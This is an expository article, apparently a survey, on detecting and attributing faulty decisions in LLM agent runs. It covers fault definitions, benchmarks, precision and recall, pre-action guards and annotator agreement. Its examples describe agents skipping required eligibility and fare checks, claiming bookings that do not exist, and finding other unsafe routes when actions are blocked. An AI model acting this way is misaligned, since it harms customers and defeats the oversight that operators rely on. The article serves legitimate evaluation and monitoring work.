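# Detecting Faulty Decisions in LLM Agent Pipelines: Labels, Classifiers and the Meaning of Their Scores

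## The task, and the counts behind every score

An agent pipeline is a system in which one or more language models carry out a task through a sequence of decisions and tool calls. A model reads a request, calls a tool (such as a database query or a payment service), reads the result and chooses the next step, until it stops. Its decisions include which tool to call, what to send it, which result to rely on and when to stop. Some of these decisions are wrong, even in runs whose final result looks fine. A fault detector is a program that reads the record of a run and marks the decisions, or the whole runs, that it classes as faulty. People build detectors mostly because a live deployment can produce thousands of runs a day (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026, *Willful Disobedience*), which is more than anyone reads.

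### A run in the log

Engineers call the record of a run a log, a trace, a transcript or a trajectory. *Tracing*, OpenAI's guide to its logging system, describes a real log that began with a single user message. The main agent handed parts of the work to two subagents, and 97 seconds later the log held 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The log includes the input and output of each model response, and the tool name, arguments and, where available, result of each tool call. A decision appears as ordinary output, usually a tool call with its arguments, and is not marked as good or bad. Logs can also be long. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, worked with runs of tens to a few hundred entries. One entry had 13,802 characters before they condensed it to a line of 245.

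A refund makes a good small example. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate the case instead of paying. Here is a shortened log from such a desk, with invented details:

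| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer (email address) | customer found |
| 2 | lookup_order (order number) | order belongs to this customer, total €120 |
| 3 | get_policy (item) | full refund within 30 days |
| 4 | issue_refund (order number, €120) | refund issued |
| 5 | reply | message confirming a refund of €120 |

The agent issued this refund without calling check_eligibility, which the procedure requires before any money moves. Every call it made succeeded, the customer was entitled to the money, the amount is right and the reply is true. A check of the final result passes the run because the end state matches the expected one (this order, refunded, €120). But the next customer may have bought the item two months ago, too late for a refund, and an agent that skips the eligibility check will pay that customer too. Mohammadi's version of the payment tool will not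 prevent this, because it accepts a refund without an eligibility check, as a real payments interface would.

The share of faulty decisions that a final check catches can depend on how often they happen to produce a wrong result. Mohammadi made 50 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check and refunded the full price, an equally bad decision in every run. In 25 of them, the full price was the correct amount, so the end state was correct. In the other 25, the shop was owed a restocking fee, so the agent refunded too much, and comparing the amounts would reveal the error.

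It also matters what counts as the "final result". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Checking the database is better than believing the message, but it doesn't show how the agent reached the result. In the banking tasks of *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, the outcome checker confirms that the agent filed a dispute about the right transaction. The benchmark needs a separate grader to check whether the agent first gave the customer the required disclosures.

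*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches by violating mandatory constraints. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) reports that, among simulated patient-advocacy cases, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome broke a procedural rule on the way. Some instances are milder than the refund. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and received a perfect score from the benchmark. However, it never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations, and it remarked that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. "Corrupt" may be too strong a word for that remark, even if it suits an unauthorised payment.

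Decisions look different outside customer service. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models from tables of data. Such an agent might decide how to divide the data into training and test parts, how to turn a text column into numbers, or which kind of model to fit. One fault they list is fitting the column encoder, which turns text into numbers, on the test data. This leaks information from the test part into training and can make the final accuracy figure too high, so a check of that figure alone can score the pipeline higher because of the fault.

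### Detecting, locating, naming

A detector that reads the refund log could report that the run contains a fault, that the fault lies at step 4, or that the agent skipped a required check. Detecting, locating and naming a fault are separate tasks, and a program can be good at one and poor at another.

Mohammadi scored detection, location and fault type separately. A language model instructed to check every step read 300 runs with one fault each and detected 257 of the faults. Of those, it identified the exact step in 217 and gave the wrong type in 74. In 50 runs, the agent had looked up the policy for a product code that did not exist. The model flagged all 50, but in 35 it reported a wrong tool instead of an invented argument. Looking up a policy for a nonexistent product is arguably also a useless call, so some of the type errors come from overlap between the categories. Most of the location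 errors came from runs that ended too early. The fault in those runs is a missing action, and the step number assigned to it is a matter of convention.

Performance can differ widely between the jobs. Zhang and colleagues planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and asked language models to diagnose the logs. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, the best result for locating the fault was 31%, and no model got both right in more than 22%. These figures are only a loose guide to diagnosing faulty decisions, because the planted faults were breakdowns in the agents' surroundings, such as a slow tool or a corrupted response.

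Locating a fault is also difficult because it often becomes visible only at a later step. The annotation guide of *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in agent runs, gives the example of a tool call that fails because the agent committed to an unsupported assumption several steps earlier. In this case, the annotators mark the assumption as the fault.

Some of the literature skips detection. *RecordRoute* (2026) defines its task as a function that takes a trajectory and the user's request and returns the responsible agent, the step, and the type of error. The input is always a failed run. This suits debugging, but someone must already know that the run failed, so the refund run above would never be used as input.

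### After the run or before the action

Checking each action before it takes effect could prevent the loss of the €120, which reading the log after the run cannot recover. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the agent proposes an action, and a fixed program inspects it together with the current state and either allows or refuses it. After a refusal, the agent can repair the action and try again. The support desk would need only one rule, which refuses issue_refund unless the log already contains a passed eligibility check.

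The same paper argues that later checks miss actions that take effect but do the wrong thing, since a test passes if it does not cover the damaged part. This is a strong argument against tests of the end result, but a weaker one against a review of the whole log, where a reviewer can find the missing call. The reviewer can also use everything that followed the decision, while a check before the action has only what came earlier. Stopping bad actions also does not by itself produce good runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports one experiment in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that this result comes from a single study.

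Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time in an after-the-fact review, but before the action it can delay a refund that a customer is owed. A detector's score in one role is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in the other. Du and colleagues ran their detector on the logs of completed runs. Based on those results, they suggest it could serve as a safeguard before execution, a role they only simulated.

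### From verdicts to counts

Some detectors are ordinary code, like the eligibility rule. Many are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess an output or a trajectory. Mohammadi's judge receives the written procedure, the full log and a list of six fault types. It must return its reasoning, a yes or no on whether the run is faulty, the number of the first wrong step, the type of fault, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. According to Anthropic's guide, code costs little to run and gives repeatable results, but it mishandles valid variations that its author did not foresee. A model can handle such variations, but it can give a different answer when run again and needs calibration against human graders.

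Scoring works the same way for either kind. Take 100 decisions for which the correct verdicts are available; these are the ground-truth labels. Ten of the decisions are faulty. The detector flags 12, and 8 of those 12 really are faulty. Every decision then falls into one of four cells, in a table that statisticians call the confusion matrix:

| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 true positives (TP) | 4 false positives (FP) | 12 |
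| Not flagged | 2 false negatives (FN) | 86 true negatives (TN) | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the detector raised a flag. All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate (prevalence) | share of all decisions that are faulty | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged decisions that are faulty | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/12 = 0.67 |
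| Recall (sensitivity) | share of faulty decisions that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | share of clean decisions that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 4/90 = 0.04 |
| Specificity | share of clean decisions that it leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 86/90 = 0.96 |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions with the right verdict | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 94/100 = 0.94 |
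| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 16/22 = 0.73 |

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives, which is 4 here. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is two-thirds, since the false positives make up a third of all flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean decisions that are flagged, about one in 23.

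Accuracy is the least useful number in the table because a detector that never flags anything still gets all 90 clean decisions right and scores 0.90, while one that finds eight of the ten faults scores only 0.94. The problem gets worse as faults get rarer. *KCO*, a paper on predicting software defects, gives the example of a minority class that makes up 1% of the data, where a classifier that never predicts that class reaches 99% accuracy.

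A detector that never flags anything has no true positives, so its F1 is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), and substituting the counts gives the form in the table. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, trace the measure to van Rijsbergen's 1979 work on document search. They also note a long-standing concern that the average of precision and recall is not a probability of anything, because precision is a proportion of the flagged items and recall is a proportion of the faulty ones.

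Many detectors produce a graded score, and the counts depend on the threshold at which that score becomes a flag. Du and colleagues scored decisions from 0 to 100 and flagged those below 60. Sharma and colleagues tried a threshold of 65 on one of their scores, and it flagged 48% of the runs that had failed the benchmark's own final check. A higher threshold would catch more of the failed runs, but the successful runs averaged only 13 points more, so it would soon flag those too. In the example of 100 decisions, suppose a looser threshold on the same detector flags the two missed faults along with 20 more clean decisions. Recall rises to 1.00, precision drops to 10/34, or 0.29, and F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.45.

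F1 leaves out the 86 true negatives. If we add 900 clean decisions to the example and the detector correctly passes all of them, the false-alarm rate drops from 4.4% to 0.4%, but F1 stays at 0.73. Hand and colleagues consider this acceptable in document search, where the number of irrelevant documents left out of the results doesn't matter, but less so in medical diagnosis, where identifying healthy people correctly is also important. Fault detection in agent logs seems closer to diagnosis, since most decisions in a working pipeline are presumably clean and the reviewers' workload depends on how the detector treats them. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that F1, like accuracy, can be misleadingly high when one class far outnumbers the other. Where faults are the larger class, even a detector that flags everything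 gets a high F1. Mohammadi leads with recall and specificity for a related reason. Each is a proportion within the faulty or the clean items alone, so unlike precision and F1, neither depends on how many of each kind the test set holds.

The number of true negatives also depends on whether one counts decisions or runs. If a detector raises one false alarm in a clean run of 20 decisions, counting decisions gives one false positive and 19 true negatives, while counting runs gives one false positive and no true negatives. Du and colleagues counted decisions and Mohammadi counted runs, so their F1 scores cannot be compared.

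## Deciding what counts as a faulty decision

Every count in a confusion matrix depends on the labels, which depend on how the labelers define a fault. Studies of agent logs use several definitions, which can identify quite different steps in the same run as faulty.

### One booking, seven steps

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 June. The user can afford one ticket. The agent's written procedure tells it to recheck the fare just before paying. Here is the log, again with invented details:

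| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the fare table | June and July flights, side by side |
| 2 | copies out the flights on the 14th, from the July column | three flights with times and prices, but no month |
| 3 | looks up the user's baggage preference | cabin bag only |
| 4 | chooses the cheapest flight on the list | the 09:40, at €90 |
| 5 | enters the passenger's name | seat held |
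| 6 | opens the payment page without rechecking the fare | payment page (the fare is still €90) |
| 7 | pays, with no right to a refund | receipt for 14 July |

The run fails because the ticket is for the wrong month. The definitions in the literature mark these steps:

| Definition of a fault | Steps marked |
|---|---|
| A decision that was wrong on the information then available | 2, 6 |
| The same, plus later steps that depend on the mistake | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
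| A fault that a stage introduces instead of passing on | 2, 6 |
| A breach of the written procedure | 6 |
| The earliest decisive error | 2 |
| The first failure from which the agent did not recover | 2 |
| The earliest step after which every continuation fails | 7 |

No step appears in every row. A detector that flags step 2 and nothing else has a recall of 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the row.

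### Judging a step by what the agent knew

*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) grades each step of a run by the evidence the agent had. A step gets +1 if it is factually correct "given the available evidence" and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. A sensible tool call that times out gets 0, so the agent isn't penalized for events outside its control.

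Step 2 of the booking is wrong by this standard because the table showed the June flights and the agent copied the July ones. Step 6 is wrong too, because the agent skipped the check when it could not have known that the fare had not changed. Steps 4 and 7 are harder to judge because "available" can mean the latest result or everything since the start of the run. The list had no month on it, so choosing from it and paying look sensible if only the list counts. However, the fare table and the user's request were still in the log, and a strict annotator might expect the agent to look at them again before spending money.

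Annotators also need a log that records what the agent saw. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs from an earlier dataset that kept only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably tell which step caused the failure.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three grades for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. In both papers, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something independent. In the booking, this rule makes steps 4, 5 and 7 faulty, but not the baggage lookup at step 3. Annotators then don't have to argue over whether an agent deserves credit for carrying out a bad plan well. The rule also turns one misreading into four faulty steps, so a test set built this way gives more weight to early,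 uncorrected mistakes.

### Faults that a stage introduces

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, take nearly the opposite position. They count a pipeline stage as faulty if it introduces a fault instead of passing on an earlier one, whatever the effect on the final answer. Their detector, RAGLog, reads logs of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using passages fetched from a document collection. A run has up to five stages, including a retriever that finds passages, a reranker that sorts them and may drop some, and a generator that writes the answer.

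One of their examples is a company chatbot that correctly explains what "GDPR" stands for. The retriever had missed the section that defines the term, and the model answered from its training. The retriever is still faulty, since the next question may concern a company rule that no model has learned. Such cases are common in their data, where 202 of the 551 natural runs with a faulty stage ended in a correct answer.

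The booking can be divided into three stages: search (steps 1 and 2), choice (steps 3 and 4) and payment (steps 5 to 7). The search stage is then faulty because of the misreading. The choice stage is not faulty, because the agent picked the cheapest flight from the list it received. The payment stage is faulty because of the skipped check, if the rules for that stage mention the check.

In RAGLog, Naveed and colleagues make an exception for the retriever and the reranker. They assess both against the user's original question, even when an earlier stage has garbled it, so either can be labelled faulty because of an earlier mistake. This affects only 4 of the 1,500 natural test runs and at most 32 of the 480 runs with injected faults. But if we assess the choice stage in the same way, against the request for a June flight, it counts as faulty too.

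### Breaking a written rule

A written procedure gives annotators something firmer to check. *Beyond Task Completion* defines policy compliance for a run τ, where A(t) is the agent's action at step t:

I(τ) = 1 if A(t) satisfies the policy at every step t, and 0 otherwise.

The formula classifies the run as a whole, and an LLM judge then identifies the offending turns. In the booking, only step 6 breaks the procedure, which has no rule against reading the wrong column. The paper uses separate checks for other errors, such as ignoring the user's stated preferences. Six checks combined found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures cover more than breaches of procedure, because one check is whether the agent answered every direct question.

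This definition requires a policy. Where none exists, the paper uses the agent's instructions instead. It acknowledges that this approach cannot cover rules that experts follow but have not written down. The yes-or-no verdict also treats a skipped fare check and an unauthorised payment as equally bad.

### The decisive error

Much of the work on failed runs defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. This definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced the Who&When dataset of 184 failed runs.

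Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the resulting run τ(i,t). Then

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise.

If several mistakes have Δ = 1, the label goes to the one with the smallest t.

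In the booking, reading the June column at step 2 would have led to the right ticket, so step 2 qualifies. Step 4 also qualifies if the correct action there was to return to the fare table, and step 7 qualifies if the correct action there was not to pay. The earliest-error rule selects step 2.

The weak point is the adjustment of later actions, which, read literally, makes every action after the correction correct too. Even step 6 then qualifies, because an agent that rechecks the fare and then does everything right does not pay for a July flight, although the recheck contributed nothing to this success. If the agent had also skipped some harmless check at step 1, correcting that and every later action would also lead to success, so the harmless slip would become the earliest decisive error. On this reading, the formula picks the first mistake of any kind that the agent made while success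 was still possible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this, since they point out that many mistakes do not cause a failure. A narrower reading lets later steps change only in response to the correction. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the responsible step, comes closer to this reading. Its LLM judge considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether the run would have succeeded if continued from the corrected state. Step 6 then no longer qualifies. Under either reading, the label depends on what would have happened in a run that never took place, and the Who&When annotators judged this by reading logs, without rerunning the agents.

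The earliest-error rule is also a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that several steps may pass the test and that, following the benchmark's protocol, it selects the earliest. *DeFA* instead gives priority to the step that explains the failure most directly. In one example with linked errors at steps 12, 16 and 19, it selects step 16, as the benchmark's annotators did.

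The instructions to the Who&When annotators also differ from the formula. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator should choose the agent with the most serious one, then pick a step by that agent. If one agent had searched for the flight and another had paid for it, an annotator could reasonably consider the non-refundable payment more serious and mark step 7. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the annotator must still choose an agent, so a detector that finds no fault in such a run is always counted as wrong.

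A successful run has no decisive errors, because Δ is 1 only if the run failed. This definition excludes the refund without an eligibility check, along with many other bad decisions. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, between 3.8% and 14% of steps were incorrect, depending on the source of the tasks.

Critical-error labels also leave most mistakes in failed runs unmarked. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, and one in each run was critical. Of the other 331, agents later repaired 205, another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were left uncorrected but had no effect. In one of those 22, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count. A detector that flagged all 381 errors and nothing else would have a precision of 13% against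 the critical-error labels.

*DCFA* (2026) argues that the narrow target is the most useful place to repair a failed task. It contrasts this target with those of AgentErrorBench, which marks mistakes that set off a cascade, and TRAIL, which marks all errors in a run. The argument is sound for someone debugging one failure, but an operator who wants to know how often an agent makes bad decisions needs something closer to TRAIL's list.

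Even for debugging, "correct" may have more than one meaning. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another would have accepted starting with code. The analysts blame different steps, though neither is careless. The paper therefore collects a set of plausible faulty steps, each with a reason and the action the annotator would have preferred. Experts in the study disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) sets a single standard, the first point at which the run deviates from what an ideal agent would have done. Someone must still decide what that agent would have done. In the booking example, it might have asked for June flights only, in which case the run first deviates at step 1.

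### Did not recover, or could not

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels the "first unrecoverable failure" in 170 failed runs. Annotators mark every failure, then select from the causal chain the earliest failure that the agent does not recover from. In the booking example this is step 2, since the agent never notices the wrong month.

TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, has a definition that sounds similar but works differently. Let Ω be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The failure step is

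t* = min { t : Ω = 0 for every feasible continuation of the run after step t }.

Until step 7, the agent could have gone back to the fare table. At step 7 it spent money it could not get back, so t* = 7. Barke and colleagues look at what the agent actually did next, while the formula in TraceElephant covers everything it could have done. The value of t* also depends on what counts as success. If the user could afford a second ticket and buying one counted as success, the agent could still succeed after step 7.

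Annotators probably cannot apply this formula literally. Many of TraceElephant's tasks are research questions or software repairs, in which an agent can usually change course until it submits its work, so failure should become inevitable late in the run. But in two of the three systems studied, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the labelled steps cluster near the beginning, where the agents make their plans. The annotators seem to have marked where the run went wrong rather than where failure became inevitable.

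TraceElephant also considers each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, TraceElephant labels the fact-checking agent's step. Suppose the missing check at step 6 had been a date check assigned to a separate verifier. This principle would then mark step 6, but the formula would still mark step 7, because the agent at step 7 could have declined to pay.

Barke and colleagues describe a run from Who&When in which two definitions of a faulty decision lead to different labels. The agents recovered from the marked mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving an invented file or path. Barke and colleagues label this later error and present their label as the stricter target for debugging. But the earlier mistake still qualifies under the literal decisive-error formula,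 so each label may be right by its own definition.

### Steps, spans, stages and runs

The fault rate depends on the unit of labelling. RAGLog's natural test set has 670 faulty stages among 6,000 (11%), but 551 faulty runs among 1,500 (37%). TRAIL locates errors by span, a single recorded operation in a trace, such as a model call or a tool call.

"Step" has no standard size either. In one system that Barke and colleagues studied, a step is an entry in a troubleshooting guide and contains eight smaller steps on average. The median run there has 3 steps, compared with 36 in their retail customer-service runs. The same baseline judge found the exact step in 80% of the troubleshooting runs and 30% of the retail runs. Some of that difference must come from the number of steps to choose from, since a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time.

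Two datasets can count the steps of the same system differently. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's runs have almost 80 steps in Who&When but contain about 29 model calls on average. Who&When splits the reasoning about which agent should speak next into several steps. An allowance of "within five steps" therefore covers a different amount of work in each dataset. The size of the allowance can also change which method looks best. On the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, giving a model the log one step at a time worked better than giving it the whole log at once when the answer had to be within one step (14.7% against 12.1%). When the answer could be within five steps, giving it the whole log worked better (43.1% against 33.6%).

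### The decision or the evidence of it

In the booking, the decision that caused the failure is at step 2, but the first result that reveals it is the receipt at step 7. If an annotator marks the cause and a detector flags the receipt, their answers will be five steps apart, even though both may have identified the same error. OpenClawBench's guide instructs annotators to mark the cause, which is the unsupported assumption rather than the failed call.

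In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) report a result that may come partly from such a mismatch. They gave eight language models 400 short synthetic traces, each with one critical step. The models named the exact step in 9% to 15% of cases, but 77% to 94% of their answers were within one step of it. In a six-step trace, a random guess would be right 17% of the time. If the traces are about that short, the models did worse than chance at naming the exact step but were usually within one step of it, which looks more like a constant shift in their answers than poor diagnosis.

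Mazaheri and Mazaheri suggest two causes. Some models may count from 1 while the labels count from 0, or the models and labels may differ in whether they point to the decision or to the observation that exposed it. One appendix has the models pointing to the tool call and the labels to what follows, but another has the reverse. Their written convention also puts an action and its immediate result in the same numbered turn, so pointing to that result would not change the number. I therefore think the counting explanation is somewhat more likely than their account suggests, though a delayed observation could still cause a shift.

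An easy test would be to shift every answer by one and score again. Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat the exact-step figure as exploratory until someone audits the step boundaries. One language model wrote all the traces and labels, and no person validated a sample.

Differences in step numbering cannot explain every low score. The Who&When annotators counted steps from 0, and the prompt that asked a model to read the whole log at once explained this convention with an example. On the Magentic-One logs, accepting answers within one step of the label raised that method's accuracy only from 4.4% to 12.1%, so most of its answers were off by more than one step.

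### Questions to settle before labelling

A written definition should let two annotators who agree on the facts of the booking mark the same steps. It needs to answer at least these questions:

- Does the annotator judge a decision by the latest result, by everything in the log so far, or by what became known later?
- If a step relies on an earlier mistake, is it faulty too, and what ends the chain?
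- Do harmless mistakes count, and mistakes that the agent later repaired?
- Which document contains the rules, and what happens where it is silent?
- Can a successful run contain a fault, and can a failed run contain none?
- May a run have several faults? If only one gets the label, is it the earliest, the most serious or the most direct cause?
- If the definition depends on a correction, which later steps may change, and how much?
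- When two approaches to the task are both acceptable, which one is the standard?
- What is one step, does counting start at 0 or 1, and does the label go to the decision or to the result that exposed it?
- Where does the label for a missing action go, given that the log has no entry for it?

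## Getting labels from people and from language models

Even with a written definition, someone has to read the logs and apply it, which is slow. Skilled readers often mark different steps in the same run as faulty. Researchers resolve these disagreements by discussion or vote, drop the runs they cannot agree on, or have language models do some of the reading. These choices determine the labels that a detector later has to match.

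### Three experts and 184 failures

For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts in AI agents find the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. The experts worked in three rounds, a procedure that TraceElephant later followed closely:

1. The experts divided the logs equally. For each log, one expert named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked the answer as certain or uncertain.
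2. All three discussed the uncertain answers. A majority was not enough, and they continued until everyone was persuaded.
3. Each expert went through another expert's answers to check that they applied the same standard. If something looked wrong, they discussed it and relabelled the run where necessary.

The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. Some of the evidence was outside the log. When an agent failed to find a fact on the web, the annotator had to open the pages the agent had visited to see whether the fact was there. Magentic-One's long logs were so hard to annotate that Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 30 tasks for the dataset from GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools.

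The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They settled on a single label for each of these runs through discussion, but a run may still support more than one answer. The confident answers were checked less rigorously, because no second expert labelled those logs from scratch. The expert who checked them in the third round already had the first expert's answer. A mistake that the first expert was confident about could survive this check, since accepting a plausible step is easier than searching a long log for a better one.

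### Doubts about half of a sample

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures on GAIA tasks and found the labels uncertain in 14 of them. They give three reasons, and some runs have more than one:

- In 9 runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and possibly its own decisive error. In one run with four attempts, the agents first looked for a web page by scrolling and then tried a calendar.
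- In 5 runs, the fault lay between two agents. In the run just described, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In 7 runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. The rule that Who&When annotators must always choose an agent may explain some of these.

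They then compared how often two language models named the labelled step:

| Model | 15 runs with certain labels | 14 runs with doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |

Including the runs with doubtful labels changes which model scores higher. GPT-5 is ahead on the runs whose labels are certain, but over all 29 runs GPT-4o leads by roughly 34% to 31%. This may be because GPT-5 finds the real error more often and is marked wrong when the label is incorrect.

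The evidence for this is thin, though. In a set of 14 runs, 7% is a single run, so the gap between the models on the doubtful runs comes from two or three cases. An ambiguous run is also harder to diagnose, even if its label is right. Ma and colleagues noticed the problem while comparing the models' answers with the labels. If those answers influenced their review, runs the models had "failed" were more likely to end up in the doubtful group. They responded by relying less on such labels and tested a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the agents.

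Some of the mismatch between models and labels had a simpler cause, which was that GPT-4o had been given a slightly different task from the annotators. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same items separately will agree on some of them by luck. Chance-corrected measures remove that part:

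κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A κ (kappa) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two labellers and Fleiss' kappa for three or more. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but counts disagreements, and it also works when some labellers skip some items.

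Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Naveed and colleagues used two language models to label the stages of document-search pipelines, and the two agreed on 94% of stages. But if each had marked a random 12% of stages as faulty, they would have agreed on 0.12² + 0.88², or 79%. Correcting for this gives (0.94 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.71, close to the published κ of 0.72. For the embedder, the stage that turns a question into a vector for searching, κ was only 0.27. The 1,500 natural test runs contain only 10 embedder faults, so two judges can agree on almost every clean embedder while disagreeing about most of the faulty ones.

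When annotators pick one step out of many, they seldom agree by chance, so κ is close to the raw agreement. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed runs. For the critical step, κ was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench but 0.67 on 86 programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro. The programming runs are about four times as long, averaging 120 steps. The customer-service annotators also had a list of the database conditions the agent had failed to meet, which probably narrowed the search.

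For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, both from the first round of labeling, before any discussion. Agreement on the agent is easier because one agent usually takes many steps. Computing alpha requires runs with at least two independent labels, but Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among three annotators and do not state how many runs had two such labels.

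Annotators agree less when they have to mark every error instead of the critical one. In the 50 runs that Qi and colleagues examined for all local errors, κ was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and 0.38 on what later happened to the error. They counted an error only if all three annotators marked it. Their total of 381 errors leaves out steps that only two annotators considered wrong, and a detector's flag on such a step counts as a false positive.

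Clearer definitions can help people agree on labels. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted failures of agent systems by cause, type and place in the workflow. In a pilot, agreement (κ) was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. After calibration, two people labelling independently reached a κ of 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the category and the source of the reports.

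None of these measures shows that a label is right. Two annotators who misread a policy in the same way agree perfectly.

### What happens to the disputed runs

The SWE-Bench Pro figure of 0.67 and TraceElephant's 0.64 cover different kinds of sets. Qi and colleagues started with 110 programming runs and dropped from the benchmark the 24 in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Raw agreement between pairs of annotators was 67% on the remaining 86 runs. It falls to 52% if the 24 dropped runs are counted as complete disagreement.

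The three annotators split two to one on about half of the 86 runs that were kept. This follows from the average pairwise agreement of 67%, because a run has 100% agreement when all three annotators agree and 33% when one dissents. The label records only the majority's choice, so a detector that gives the dissenter's answer is counted as wrong.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, handle ambiguity differently, by labelling each of 1,243 failed runs of web-search agents with both a critical step and the smallest range of steps that would also be acceptable. Their best system named the exact step in 45% of runs and a step in the range in 59%. The range allows ambiguous runs to stay in the test without treating one step as the only correct answer. It works only if the plausible steps are close together, so it would not help much with a run whose four attempts each contain an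 error.

Filtering can go well beyond removing disputes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents that research difficult questions on the web. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work toward one small goal, and marked the harmful errors. Of these runs, 1,890 contained at least one error, and 1,000 of those became a benchmark called TELBench. To be included, a run had to meet three conditions:

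- Evidence within the run had to confirm the error.
- The boundaries between spans had to be stable.
- The run had to contain enough harmless activity, such as failed searches and tentative guesses, to make finding the error difficult.

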